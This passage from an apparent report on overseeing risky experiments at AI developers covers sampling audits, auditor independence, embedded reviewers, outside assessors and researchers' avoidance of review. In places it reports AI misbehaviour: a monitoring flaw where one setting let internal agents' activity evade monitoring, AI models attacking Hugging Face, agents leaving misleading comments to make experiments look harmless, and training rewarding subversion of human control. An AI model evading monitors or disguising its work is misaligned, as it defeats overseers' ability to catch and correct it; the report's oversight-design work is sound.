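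The estimate of 28 is still rough because a single low-risk failure accounts for 20 of it. If that experiment had passed, the estimate would be 8, and with a second failure it would be 48. The true number of breaches in the low-risk group could plausibly be from one to about 100. The developer can get a more precise estimate by combining several months of results, provided the rules have not changed much during that time.

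Auditors should also check experiments that look suspicious, but they have to leave these out of the estimate because nobody knows how many other experiments each one represents. Universities that monitor approved animal research use similar mixtures of random and targeted checks. UNC Charlotte (2023) selects about 10% of its protocols at random, and also looks at protocols with more than minimal risk, a history of problems or a new lead researcher. Mount Sinai's *Post-Approval Monitoring Program* sets inspection frequency by how much pain and distress a study involves, from once every two years to at least twice a year.

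### What a random sample misses

If one of 1,000 experiments is dangerous, a random audit of 5% of them will miss it 95% of the time. Auditing half of them would take ten times the work and still miss it half the time.

Repeated breaches are much easier to find than isolated ones. If a researcher breaks the same rule in 40 separately certified experiments, a 5% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Audits are therefore good at finding bad habits, such as a team routinely copying weights to open folders, but they will usually miss a single experiment in which an agent escapes containment.

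An audit also comes too late to undo a leak or a break-in, so a pre-approved class should contain only experiments whose occasional failure the developer could tolerate. An estimate of 28 breaches in 1,000 might be acceptable if the typical breach is the use of an unlisted dataset with a tiny model. If a breach could put a frontier agent on the open internet, even one would be unacceptable, and the developer should rely on prior approval and containment instead.

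### When the prospect of an audit deters lying

Someone who weighs costs and benefits will certify truthfully if

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from misreporting

The detection rate is the chance that an auditor who examines the experiment recognises the false statement. Suppose a false certificate saves a researcher a three-day wait for approval. The penalty for lying is losing the right to self-certify for three months, during which 20 experiments would each wait three days, for a total of 60 days. With a 5% audit rate and an 80% detection rate, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 days, which is less than the three days saved, so the researcher still gains time on average by lying. Doubling the audit rate would raise the expected penalty to 4.8 days. Extending the suspension to four months would raise it to 3.2 days, which is also more than three and requires no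 extra auditing.

Keeping records that researchers can't edit raises the detection rate, which is often better than auditing very few experiments and threatening to fire anyone who lies. Harsher penalties take little effort to introduce, but managers may be reluctant to fire a valuable researcher over a form, and researchers will notice if no one is ever fired.

The best evidence on deterrence comes from tax. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits showed that people evaded tax on only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported to the authority, but on more than a third of the income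 that only the taxpayer reported. The audits and the letters both led people to report more of this second kind of income, but had no effect on income that someone else reported.

Cluster logs resemble the reports that employers and banks send to tax authorities. A researcher gains nothing by lying about which model a job loaded if the scheduler has recorded it. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on answers that only the researcher can give, such as the purpose of the training. The size of the effects among Danish taxpayers is a poor guide to research, since taxpayers stand to gain money and file once a year, while a researcher saves a few days and may sign a certificate every week. But people who know what the records contain should still be less likely to lie about recorded facts than unrecorded ones.

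The threat of a penalty doesn't stop researchers from misreading a question, so the developer should correct honest mistakes without blame. Anyone who reports their own error before an audit should face no penalty. The auditor should describe what happened and let someone else decide whether the researcher lied, since researchers will speak less freely to a person who can punish them. An edited log would be good evidence of a lie, as would an answer that changed from "yes" to "no" with no change to the experiment.

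### Why the auditor's independence matters

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

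In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

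Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to file these false reports. Emissions at the plants they audited also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the choice of auditors. However, the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

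An AI developer's auditors are unlikely to sell clean reports or to report false findings 29% of the time. They would face subtler pressure. For example, an auditor might hope to join the research team under audit, or the head of research might control the auditor's budget. The Gujarat reforms are easy to adapt. Software can assign auditors to experiments at random, the second line can pay them from its own budget, and a second auditor can repeat 20% of the checks without knowing the first result. Any bonuses should depend on agreement with these repeat checks, because a bonus for each breach would encourage auditors to report trivial ones.

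### Monitoring animal research after approval

Animal research is a closer comparison for machine learning research than tax or pollution, because committees approve a plan and later check whether scientists followed it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs animal research at about 75 sites and requires committees to review each approved project every year. Compliance officers at the sites audited between 982 and 1,347 projects a year from 2011 to 2015. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, found that the share of audited projects with an overdue review fell from 5.6% to 2.7%, though it rose to 4.3% in 2014. Researchers kept working while a review was overdue in 25 of 53 cases in 2012 and in two of 27 in 2015.

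Each site received its own results every year alongside the national average, which may have encouraged weaker sites to improve. But the audits had no unaudited comparison group, so better reminders or new staff could also explain the change. An overdue review is much easier to spot than an experiment that differs from its description.

The lapses were concentrated at a few sites. In a typical year, about 80% of sites had none, while 14% had lapses in more than a tenth of their audited projects. Four sites were in that worst group in at least three of the five years. If errors at an AI developer are similarly concentrated, an auditor who examined two or three whole teams could easily find nothing. A better audit would sample experiments from every team, then check more from the teams that fail.

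South Korea requires this kind of monitoring by law. In *The status of postapproval monitoring operation*, Lee, Ahn and Roh (2025) surveyed 30 people involved, including facility managers, committee administrators and researchers. Most said that the committee or the facility's management chose which experiments to check, and nobody mentioned random selection. Half named a staff shortage as a difficulty, and 14 named researchers' lack of awareness or cooperation. Opponents of remote monitoring most often objected that it is hard to know from a distance what is really happening in an animal facility.

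That objection is weaker for machine learning. An auditor can read the code, settings and logs from anywhere, usually without telling the researcher first. UNC Charlotte, by contrast, agrees on a date with the lead researcher and says in advance which records it will examine. The notice is considerate, and probably unavoidable if the auditors want to meet everyone, but it also gives people time to tidy up before the audit.

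### Screening every record with AI

A language model could read every certificate along with its code and logs, and flag the ones that look wrong. Suppose it flags 60 of 1,000 certificates, and an auditor confirms that 15 of the 60 are wrong. The auditor then reads a random 47 of the 940 that the model didn't flag, and finds one wrong. Because the auditor read one in 20 of the unflagged certificates, the best estimate is that 20 of them are wrong. That makes 35 wrong certificates in total, of which the model caught 15, or 43%. A developer that uses AI screening therefore still needs random audits to learn what the screening misses.

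Even so, a 43% chance of catching a dangerous experiment is far better than the 5% chance from a small random sample. The model can also read each job within minutes of its start, when stopping the job might still help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division of work for outside audits, with continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as system settings, and periodic deeper assessments of those that change slowly, such as governance.

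The 43% could be too optimistic for the worst cases. An AI agent that wrote the experiment's code may miss the same risks the model misses, or leave comments that make the experiment look harmless. To test for this, the second line can plant false certificates, some with misleading comments, and count how many the model flags.

### Proposals for AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that developers should have an internal audit team, the third line, that is independent of senior management. The team would mostly check whether the second line's audits work, rather than audit experiments itself. Schuett thinks it could also give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and take reports from whistleblowers. But it would add friction, senior managers could bring it under their influence, and its quality would depend on its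 staff.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and logging), and of governance. Auditing a sample of certificates is mostly a system audit. Gomez and colleagues expect system audits to need fewer scarce AI specialists than model audits, and their conclusions to stay accurate for longer. They also estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. A yearly audit could therefore miss problems through three releases, which is a good reason to check certificates monthly.

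For sensitive information, they favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what each one can see. Managers find it harder to pressure outsiders, but every extra person with access to code and logs is a security risk. The company may also be the outsiders' main customer, as the factories were for auditors in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

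These proposals assume that someone at the company understands the experiments. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) doubt that this will remain true as AI does more of the work. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that they completed most of a task from a high-level request. They also found that by June 2026, human reviewers in open-source AI projects wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on code changes with traces of AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, before such traces appeared. The figure for changes without these traces had also fallen, to 46%, so AI may not be the only cause, unless much of its use left no trace.

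In a comprehension audit, the team responsible for a piece of research explains it to independent auditors, who have already studied the code and results. The team may use an AI assistant to find and display its work but not to answer questions. Team members don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field could, but at least one of them must understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. The team gets little notice of the audit, so that it can't cram. The auditors pass, conditionally pass or fail the team, which can appeal to a review board. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work.

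If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues would also select some projects based on warning signs, such as a drop in human review. They suggest reporting the results of these audits separately from the random ones.

Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. That may be hard to achieve when a failed audit holds up a release and everyone knows who took part. The grading is also untested, and auditors may disagree about what counts as adequate understanding. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose a pilot with no binding consequences.

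A developer could start smaller by adding a short conversation to some of its sampling audits. The auditor would ask the researcher to explain, without help from an AI assistant, what the agent ran and how they know each answer on the certificate is true.

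## Reviewers and safety champions inside research teams

An AI developer can place a risk specialist in a research team as an embedded reviewer, or ask one of the researchers to serve as a safety champion. Either could find a mistake at the planning meeting, before any harm is possible, whereas a sampling audit may find it a month after the experiment ran.

### How the two roles differ

| | Embedded reviewer | Safety champion |
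|---|---|---|
| Reports to | The risk function | The research manager |
| Time | Full time | A few hours a week, alongside research |
| Authority | Approves or refuses some experiments within written limits | Gives advice and can send an experiment to a higher tier |
| Training | Knows risk or security and has to learn the team's research | Knows the research and takes a course in risk |
| Who judges their performance | The head of the risk function | The research manager |

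Software companies make a similar distinction. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) separates placing security staff in development teams from naming a developer as security champion. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), a study of practitioners, describes a champion who liaises between the security team and the developers so the developers can concentrate on building features.

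A champion should not be able to approve experiments. The manager who wants the experiment also decides the champion's next promotion, so the champion can't safely refuse and their approval means little. Letting champions move experiments to a higher tier is much safer, since the worst result is an unnecessary review.

Champions cost more than they seem to, because their time doesn't appear in the risk function's budget. If a developer with 200 researchers appoints one champion for every ten and each spends four hours a week on the role, that comes to 80 hours a week, the equivalent of two full-time reviewers.

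### A normal week

At the team's Monday planning meeting, a researcher proposes fine-tuning a small model on unlisted chemistry papers and copying the weights to a folder that another team can read. Under the illustrative tiers, moving weights out of restricted storage requires prior approval, which can take up to two days. The embedded reviewer at the meeting suggests giving the other team access to the restricted storage instead, so that the experiment needs only a notice.

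A colleague asks the champion whether an internal software server counts as network access. The champion says it does because the server connects to the internet, which settles the question without a formal review. The champion also tells the class owner that the wording is confusing.

A researcher requests approval to train a small model to lie, to test a lie detector. The reviewer has written authority to decide on Tier 3 experiments with models below the capability limit, so they can decide the same afternoon.

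A request to test a frontier agent with its safeguards off arrives on Thursday. The reviewer doesn't have the authority to approve it, so it goes to the panel. The reviewer can save the panel time by writing a page on what the agent can access and which safeguards the team considered. On Friday, the reviewer reads the week's notices and asks about anything odd.

Embedding reviewers in teams can make requests wait longer. Suppose five teams each send 90 requests a week, and each of five reviewers can handle 100. If every reviewer serves one team, the average time to a decision is half a working day, as in the earlier queueing example. If all five share a single queue, it falls to about an hour, because an idle reviewer can take a request from a busy team. To match that, embedded reviewers would have to average about 18.5 minutes per review instead of 24. Knowing the team's code could plausibly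 save that much time, but a developer should also let reviewers pass work to each other when they are busy or on holiday.

### Security champions in software companies

Security champions are the closest well-established equivalent of safety champions. Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) observe that agile software teams often neglect security because they don't prioritise it or don't see why it matters to their project. A champion can explain to colleagues why security matters to the code they are writing that week.

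Most of the research examines how security champions work rather than whether they prevent security flaws. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* surveyed 73 champions at a large Norwegian software company and interviewed 11 people there. The champions' motivations and task descriptions varied notably, even within one company. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, with one champion reading every experiment plan and another only forwarding emails. A written list of duties would help. A survey of champions at a single company can't show how its teams would have done without them.

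cryptovision (2025), a security company, published a researcher's slides that list obstacles other studies have identified. Champions lack time, have conflicting responsibilities, and may get little support or guidance from management. They also differ in motivation and skill, and often have no way to talk to each other. The researcher Cruzes, in *Do you even Champion?*, argues from studies of security champions that the way leaders work with champions affects how effective they are. So a developer that appoints champions and then leaves them alone will probably get little from them.

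ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem* cites a finding from the Building Security in Maturity Model, an industry survey, that teams with champions score 25% higher on average. This is almost no evidence of how many flaws champions prevent, because the score measures how many security practices an organisation has adopted, and having champions is one of those practices. Organisations that appoint champions probably also spend more on security in other ways.

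### Responsible AI champions and ethics owners

Microsoft has used champions for AI specifically. In 2021 Natasha Crampton, who leads its Office of Responsible AI, described a network of "Responsible AI Champs" in engineering and sales teams. They raise awareness, help colleagues follow the company's rules, advise local leaders and escalate sensitive uses of AI to the central office. Escalation matters most here because it lets a champion pass on a problem without first persuading their own manager.

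In May 2023, Microsoft reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as part of a wider job. Microsoft does not appear to have published how often champions escalate projects or what happens to those projects afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the network changes decisions.

Sociologists have studied a related group, "ethics owners", whose job is to get technology companies to deal with ethical problems. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, found that these employees had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that a tool or checklist can solve most problems, and that ethics must not get in the way of profit. An embedded reviewer would probably meet all three. The belief in talent may be the hardest to deal with, because the researchers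 do know more than the reviewer about most of their work.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers who were trying to build ethics into products. The workers struggled to get attention when their companies prioritised product launches, and to show results when managers rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships their work depended on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. The interviewees chose this work and may notice its frustrations more than its successes, but the obstacles they describe are specific enough to plan for. For example, a reviewer who relies on friendly relations with one research manager loses most of their influence when that manager moves.

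### Risk staff in banks

Banks have placed risk managers beside traders and fund managers for decades. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes how JP Morgan Private Bank did this from 2007. Its embedded risk managers reported both to the business and to an independent risk function. They met the portfolio managers face to face and kept asking what would happen if their assumptions were wrong. Kaplan and Mikes also warn that embedded risk managers can "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them.

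In 2012, traders in another part of the same bank, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The office had its own risk staff. According to a US Senate investigation, it breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and the usual response was to raise or ignore the limit. JPMorgan's own inquiry concluded in 2013 that some of the office's senior risk staff had not felt independent enough to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the central risk function. The risk staff worked close to the traders, as embedding intends, and the warnings were on record, but nobody used them to stop the trading.

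Broader evidence also favours strong risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how much the chief risk officer earned relative to the chief executive. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may have chosen both stronger risk functions and safer loans, so the study can't prove that the risk officers made the difference. It also scored each risk function as a whole, so it doesn't show whether embedding risk staff helps.

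### Keeping reviewers independent

Reviewer capture happens when reviewers, even honest ones, come to see a team's interests as their own. A reviewer eats lunch with the researchers, hears how hard they have worked on an experiment and wants it to succeed. Refusing it would immediately disappoint a friend, while approving it will most likely cause no harm. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor, investigated why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks so poorly before the financial crisis. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The supervisors worked for a public agency and were not paid by the banks, so having a separate employer is not enough to prevent capture.

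An embedded reviewer still needs, at minimum, a separate reporting line. The risk function should set the reviewer's pay and write the performance review. Research managers can comment on whether the reviewer answers quickly and understands the work, but their opinion of particular refusals should not affect that review.

Reviewers who escalate a concern to the head of risk need the right to delay the experiment until they get an answer, because the concern may be useless once the experiment has started. A reviewer could be allowed to hold an experiment for up to two working days, after which the head of risk must release it or extend the hold. Champions should be able to contact the head of risk without going through their own manager, although they may be reluctant to do so because the manager will often guess who complained.

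Protected time is probably the most important remedy for champions. If a manager expects as much research from a champion as from everyone else, the four hours a week are unpaid overtime, and a champion with a deadline will skip them. The manager should lower the champion's research targets by 10% and include the safety work in the champion's performance review. Otherwise the job will tend to go to junior people who find it hard to say no and will also struggle to challenge a senior colleague.

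Rotating embedded reviewers limits how attached they become to a team, but it also loses their knowledge of the team's work. A reviewer who needs three months to understand that work and moves every year spends a quarter of their time learning. Moving every two years halves that share. I lean towards two years, with second readings to catch a loss of independence earlier, since it can apparently happen well before a rotation is due.

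In a second reading, a reviewer from outside the team reads some of the embedded reviewer's decisions without knowing the outcome. Suppose they read 100 decisions and disagree about ten, and in nine of those the embedded reviewer approved an experiment that the second reader would have refused. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, the embedded reviewer would be the more lenient one in nine or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. This doesn't prove capture, because the embedded reviewer may have known, for instance, that the team had closed the network connection that worried the second reader. The two reviewers should discuss the nine cases before anyone draws conclusions. If the embedded reviewer can't explain most of them, the risk function should narrow that reviewer's authority or move them.

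Second readings would also reveal reviewers who refuse too often in order to prove their independence. Researchers soon stop telling such a reviewer about their plans, and the developer loses the early advice that made embedding the reviewer worthwhile.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement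 all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists, but apparently agree that its work has been divided by subject. This can be sensible, because a specialist in biological risk who works with the people training biology models will hear about a worrying experiment sooner than a central team would. If the specialists all report to the head of safety, they also have a manager outside the research teams. The public account doesn't cover who sets their pay, whether they also have research targets, or whether they can stop an experiment.

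Constantin points out that no single team now has the whole picture. This could matter for an experiment that combines hazards, such as an agent that can both break into a laboratory's computers and design a pathogen, because each specialist might find their own part acceptable. A developer that divides its risk staff this way needs someone to review the combinations, and the panel for Tier 4 experiments would be a natural choice. There is no public evidence yet that the change has made OpenAI's reviews better or worse.

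### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside assessors can work on site too. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. Changing a single setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from a different source, and much of it could then avoid monitoring. METR thought people were unlikely to spot this without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

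After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The investigation was planned for two days, but early drafts of their report raised questions that required more visits. They could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

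On September 12, Sam Altman promised assessors access like that of employees, following a similar promise by Anthropic. Later that month OpenAI published its principles for such work, one of which gives it time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November has four parts:

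- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A separate test of its monitors is tentatively planned.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
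- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the company's tests for problems such as deception.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace and devices.

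If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report, but the public version can't include results about unreleased models, which matter most for research-stage risk. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

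The rules on talking to staff are also strict. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

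Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to say when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. I think that is correct, because readers can do little to allow for gaps they don't know about.

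Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the assessment's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though the assessment may still make the models safer.

An embedded reviewer decides whether a particular experiment may run, and can informally ask any colleague about it. These assessors instead judge whether the company's tests, monitors and safeguards work, and none of the published terms lets them stop an experiment. They can, however, tell the public about a problem, and they don't depend on OpenAI for promotion. They may still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled its details, so Transluce has some reason to soften its criticism.

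Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments because a developer's internal systems change quickly. American regulators already do something similar by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and keeping examiners at the largest banks. Assessors with a permanent presence are more likely to start serving the company's interests, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, making them wait before taking a job at a company they assessed, and having off-site colleagues check their findings. Rotation will be difficult while so few people are qualified.

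Outside assessors could also check the embedded reviewers. They could read 100 of the reviewers' decisions, including any that executives overruled, to see whether the reviewers ever stop an experiment the company badly wants to run.

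## How and why researchers avoid review

Embedded reviewers and outside assessors can judge only the experiments they hear about, and researchers sometimes keep quiet about an experiment or describe it as safer than it is. Most of the evidence on why they do this comes from medicine, where scientists have answered surveys about how they behave towards ethics committees. The best-documented AI cases mostly concern decisions by companies and executives about products and papers, so they may not reflect what researchers do with their own experiments.

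### Forms of avoidance

Each of the common forms can also have an innocent explanation, so a developer that notices one should start by asking a question.

| Form | Example at an AI developer | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Describing work as a lower tier | A researcher calls a test of an agent with internet access an ordinary evaluation | The researcher misread the question |
| Splitting work | One large series of training runs appears as several unrelated small ones | Each run was planned only after the previous result |
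| Asking late | A notice arrives after the experiment has finished | Two colleagues each thought the other had filed it |
| Relying on informal consent | A researcher starts because a reviewer said over lunch that the idea sounded fine | The reviewer meant it as a decision |
| Moving to a less supervised setting | A project shifts to a partner's computers, where fewer rules apply | The partner had free GPUs |
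| Dropping the study | A team abandons a useful test of deception | The idea was weak |

Informal consent is probably the easiest form of avoidance to fix. When a reviewer approves an experiment over lunch after hearing one sentence about it, and sets no conditions, the reviewer and the researcher may remember the conversation differently six months later. If reviewers can record a decision in a minute, they have little reason to give it only verbally.

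A researcher can also stretch an old approval to cover new work. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* reports that publications from a medical research institute in Marseille used a single approval number 248 times between 2009 and 2021. Participants included children, healthy volunteers and obese patients, in countries including France, Senegal and Saudi Arabia. Researchers may reuse an approval for further results from the samples it originally covered, but that is unlikely to explain such varied studies. The paper lists 456 studies with possible ethical or legal problems, including some that began recruiting before they had authorisation. Because it relies on published records, its findings justify an investigation but don't prove wrongdoing.

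Researchers can avoid review by dropping a study, which breaks no rule and leaves almost no record but may be the most damaging form of avoidance. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval for international multicenter clinical studies in lower and middle-income countries* compared sites that joined the international PARITY study with sites that did not. Legal review of the study plan was compulsory at 11 of the 21 sites that did not join (52%), compared with 11 of the 46 that did (24%). The extra review may have deterred some sites, but sites that require it may differ in other ways, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

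### What researchers admit to

In a survey published in 2005 by Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 3,247 scientists funded by NIH anonymously reported their own misbehaviour. Over the previous three years, 0.3% had ignored major aspects of the rules for research on people, and 7.6% had circumvented minor ones. At the same rates, about 15 of 200 researchers at an AI developer would circumvent a minor rule in three years, and probably one or none would ignore a major one. The true rates among scientists who study people must be higher, because many of those surveyed did no such research and some of the others presumably didn't admit what they had done.

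Counting every study without a review gives a much larger but less useful number. *Do chiropractic college faculty understand informed consent* cites Matot and colleagues, who found that 24% of the articles in one medical journal over a year had not gone through an IRB. About a quarter of those looked back at existing records and may have been exempt, but 18% used invasive procedures, which is harder to excuse. An AI developer that counted every unreviewed experiment as avoidance would also overcount, because many would belong to pre-approved classes.

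### Unfair treatment as a cause

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005), in *The IRB paradox*, argue that an overzealous committee can encourage the misconduct it tries to prevent. They draw on research into organisational justice, which finds that people care about whether an employer or other authority follows a fair procedure and treats them with respect, as well as about the outcome of its decision. A researcher who gets a refusal with no reason and no chance to reply may conclude that the committee does not deserve the truth next time. They think IRBs will rarely detect the resulting deception.

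*Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) reports that in an anonymous survey, some principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, admitted to deceiving IRBs that they considered unjust. Koocher was surprised at how candid the replies were. These admissions are good evidence that a sense of injustice can motivate deception, but poor evidence of how common this is, since people with a grievance are more likely to tell a stranger about it.

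Two later surveys support parts of the argument. Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and Tabachnick (2006) asked 886 scientists to rate 45 descriptions of how an IRB might behave, and the scientists highly valued fairness and respectful treatment. Martinson and colleagues (2006) reported that scientists who felt unfairly treated were more likely to admit to misbehaviour, though their study was about fairness in scientific careers generally, not ethics committees.

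This evidence doesn't show whether the sense of injustice or the deception came first, since someone who has already misled a committee has a reason to remember it as unjust. Experiments could help. A grant summary on Grantome describes one in which people read a story about a scientist's misconduct and judge it after learning that the IRB had acted justly or unjustly. The prediction is that people will sympathize more with the scientist when the IRB was unjust. Even if that is right, sympathy for a fictional scientist is weak evidence that unjust treatment leads researchers to lie on their own forms.

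### Delay, arbitrary rules and reviewers without expertise

Researchers complain about IRBs more often because of wasted effort than because of refusals. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* examined decisions at a Thai university's tropical medicine faculty from 2010 to 2013. The committee rejected only 2% of clinical studies, but it asked for revisions to most of the 85% it approved. About half of all clinical studies received comments on their sample size. A researcher who expects eventual approval may see the revisions as a formality and start the study before it is granted.

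Some of the revisions that reviewers request have little to do with safety. Spellecy and May (2012) list common complaints about IRBs, including that they demand consent forms so long that they hinder consent, and changes meant only to improve a study's design. When several hospitals run the same trial, a change at only one of them can also spoil the comparison. Machine learning researchers would react similarly if a risk reviewer told them to use a different optimiser. The reviewer may well know less about optimisers than they do, and researchers who notice a reviewer giving bad technical advice may stop listening to that reviewer about network access. A reviewer's written decision should therefore separate the changes required for approval from suggestions.

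Unclear rules lead to both avoidance and honest error. Spellecy and May mention widespread confusion about which studies qualify for exempt or expedited review. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, a survey in Riyadh, found that only 35% of researchers agreed that a full board should evaluate every project. It cites an earlier survey in which participants called review tedious and the guidelines ambiguous. Such ambiguity leaves room for motivated optimism when researchers certify their own projects.

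Studies of computer security at work describe people who break rules while still trying to be careful. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Some who thought they could not follow the official policy had invented their own protections, usually without the security department's knowledge. The researchers called this "shadow security". An AI research team might similarly keep its own list of safe datasets because the official list is always out of date. The team's list may be better, but nobody outside the team can check it.

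Workarounds can also begin with faulty equipment. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode systems that five American hospitals used to make sure patients got the right drugs. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of medications. The study found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including unreadable barcodes, failing batteries and poor wireless connections, faults that disciplining nurses would not have fixed. An admission check that often crashes, or wrongly holds harmless jobs, would give researchers a similar reason to work around it.

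### How deviations become normal

Researchers also avoid review because everyone around them does, and after a while nobody thinks of it as avoidance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and their designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to one ring. They analysed it, decided that enough safety margin remained, and kept flying. As damage turned up on later flights, they came to treat it as expected, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. In 1985, NASA formally made the problem a constraint on launches, then waived it before every flight until the disaster. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the booster's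 manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing, but their managers overruled them.

Vaughan concludes that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. They documented the damage, reviewed it and signed for it. A series of decisions that each looked reasonable had gradually changed the standard. Threats of punishment would have done little, since hardly anyone believed they were breaking a rule.

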